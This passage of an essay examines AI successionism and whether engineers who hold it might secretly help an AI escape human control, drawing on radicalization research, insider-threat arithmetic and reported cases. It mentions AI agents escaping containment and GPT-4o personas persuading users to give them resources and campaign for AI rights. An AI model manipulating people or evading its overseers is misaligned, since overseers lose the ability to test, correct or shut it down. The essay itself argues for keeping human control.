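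A little evidence supports this. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, and that the view is even more common inside AI companies. That fits the prediction, but it is one writer's estimate, not a survey. Supporting a handover is also different from welcoming human extinction, which Teslo thinks few people do. The view may be more common inside AI companies because people who already held it were more likely to take jobs there.

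A better test would be to survey people before they join an AI company and again a few years later, and compare them with people who turned down similar jobs. If Kulveit is right, successionism should grow most among those who think AI is dangerous and build it anyway. Builders who think AI is safe have less discomfort to relieve, and people who fear AI but work elsewhere don't have to defend their jobs. If people believe in succession because the arguments persuade them, their jobs should matter little, and the belief should depend more on whether they think machines can be conscious.

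Research on dissonance suggests another test. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the task more highly, supposedly because they had no better way to explain their lie to themselves. By the same logic, a very large salary should reduce an engineer's need to justify the work with successionism. But dissonance theory is less secure than it once seemed. It predicts that people who write an essay against their own opinion will change their minds more if they felt free to refuse. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported on a related experiment that tested this with students in 39 laboratories, and those who felt free to refuse changed their minds no more than those who had little choice.

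Kulveit also points out that AIs can spread these ideas. He says some personas of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. The engineer may have heard the case for succession from the same model that is asking for her help. The case could still be true, but she should check it with someone who has less to gain.

### From opinion to action

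Even if the engineer believes machines should take over, she will probably do nothing about it. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says he used to see humanity as a stepping stone and still finds the arguments compelling, though he now disagrees with them. A person can find an argument compelling without believing it, and most people who hold an extreme belief never act on it.

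In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. People who don't care about a cause are at the bottom of the opinion pyramid. Above them are sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, then those who feel personally obliged to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists. People can skip levels, and someone near the top of one pyramid may be at the bottom of the other.

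McCauley and Moskalenko conclude, partly from opinion polls, that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. About 5% of American Muslims told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That came to roughly 50,000 adults, while perhaps hundreds took part in jihadist violence. In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) apply their model to a baseless conspiracy theory that millions of Americans believed. Some believers joined the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but they judged the threat of radical action from the movement to be relatively small.

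Many people also take part in extremist violence without holding radical ideas. McCauley and Moskalenko list motives such as revenge, status, escape from personal problems and love for someone already involved. ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology* adds comradeship. Others begin with small favours and gradually do more. A 2010 study that McCauley and Moskalenko describe compared 58 terrorists with 28 peaceful radicals and found that the terrorists had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam. If something similar holds for machine supremacy, the people who know Land's work best may not be the ones to worry about.

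The 99% figure may not apply to AI companies, though. If helping an AI is easy, more than 1% of believers might do it. A terrorist has to find weapons and may die, but an engineer needs only the access she already has. McCauley and Moskalenko stress means and opportunity, citing Humam al-Balawi, who praised jihad online for months but did nothing until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan.

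Spending time with like-minded people could also raise the share, because such groups tend to move towards more extreme versions of what they already think. Employees of leading AI companies have attended Faggella's events, and Samuel reports that people from think tanks that shape American AI policy were at his New York event. She could attend only if she agreed to name nobody except the keynote speakers. Attending a symposium is legal and doesn't place anyone above the activist level of the action pyramid. Still, an engineer who has heard a room applaud the end of human rule may feel less alone with the idea. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) ask for more research on how people's impressions of public opinion encourage or discourage violence.

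To prevent staff from helping an AI escape, companies would do better to make sure that no employee can free a model alone than to screen for successionist opinions. That safeguard works whatever the employee believes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people in the industry could help an AI escape, that 5% of them are successionists, and that 1% of those would act. That makes 500 successionists and five helpers. If one in a thousand of the other 9,500 would help because they had grown fond of a model, there would be nine or ten more helpers. Screening would cast suspicion on 495 harmless people and miss most of the helpers. McCauley and Moskalenko also warn that campaigns against ideas provoke a backlash.

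### Whether anyone has done it

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which someone cited Land, effective accelerationism or successionism while helping an AI evade its overseers. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents by September 2026 in which AI agents escaped the software environments meant to contain them. In none of the three did someone who held one of these philosophies let the agents out.

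In the closest known cases, people acted for reasons other than these philosophies. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was a person. He published conversations with it and said he had put it in touch with a lawyer at its request. He attributed his belief to his religion, and wanted Google to ask for the model's consent before experimenting on it. Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users who had become attached to it protested until the company restored it for paying customers. They helped keep a model running, but they acted openly, and many spoke of it as a friend. Ayrey said Truth Terminal had persuaded him to act on its behalf, but he also controlled it.

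The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that no successionist will ever help an AI against human control. Until recently, few models could have made much use of a helper. A company might also keep such an incident quiet, and a helper might never explain why they did it. Nobody knows how many successionists have had a chance to help an AI, but even if 1,000 had and none had done so, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

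### The case for a governed transition

Successionists can fairly object that predicting or valuing a successor to humanity is not a betrayal. Someone can expect Britain to become a republic, and hope that it does, without plotting against the king.

Many who favour a transfer of power also want it to be careful. Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary, and the guest post in Forethought's newsletter asked for strong evidence that AIs had no hidden aims. Teslo describes an essay in which Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI "arrange the world as you see fit", but only after people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) warns that the wish to replace humanity is more widespread than the word "successionism" suggests. Torres argues that many people who want posthumans to take over reject AI successionism because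 they want the posthumans to be "extensions of us". But people who hope to become posthuman with the help of an obedient AI would have no reason to free an AI that defies human control.

Leaders of AI companies argued about such a transition in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

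Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that Mills, whose report Axios published, had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by the report. Williams does not believe Amodei's denial and thinks it reasonable to infer from his writing that he supports handing control to AI.

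Amodei's distinction between driving and governing is a good one, whatever he privately believes. People can check whether a machine drives well because they agree that fewer crashes are better. A good driving record would not settle their disagreements about what a well-governed society looks like.

None of these positions supports secretly freeing an AI to prevent its shutdown. A careful transition requires people to be able to test an AI, reject it and switch it off. An engineer who secretly frees a model takes those choices away from everyone else, including successionists who wanted to see the test results. If she thinks the shutdown is wrong, she can argue against it, refuse to carry it out, resign or go public. The company can reverse a shutdown later if it keeps the model's weights, while an escape may be impossible to reverse.

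The defence is weaker when successionists use a modest claim to protect a bolder one. Kulveit accuses them of arguing that some form of succession might one day be good, then treating the forms that will probably happen if nobody prevents them as good too. Anyone who says it is wrong to keep the machines down should also say whether that applies to machines that have passed no test and that nobody has agreed to release. If it does, the engineer has the justification she was looking for, and the promise of a careful transition means little.

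Believers in senior positions could act on their views without secretly rescuing an AI. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people want humans to get out of AI's way, but that those few are "positioned in stations of great influence". An executive among them could weaken human control through ordinary decisions about what to release and how closely to supervise it, without breaking any company rule. Limits on what a single engineer can do would not prevent this, so stopping it would take directors, regulators or voters with the power to overrule the executive.
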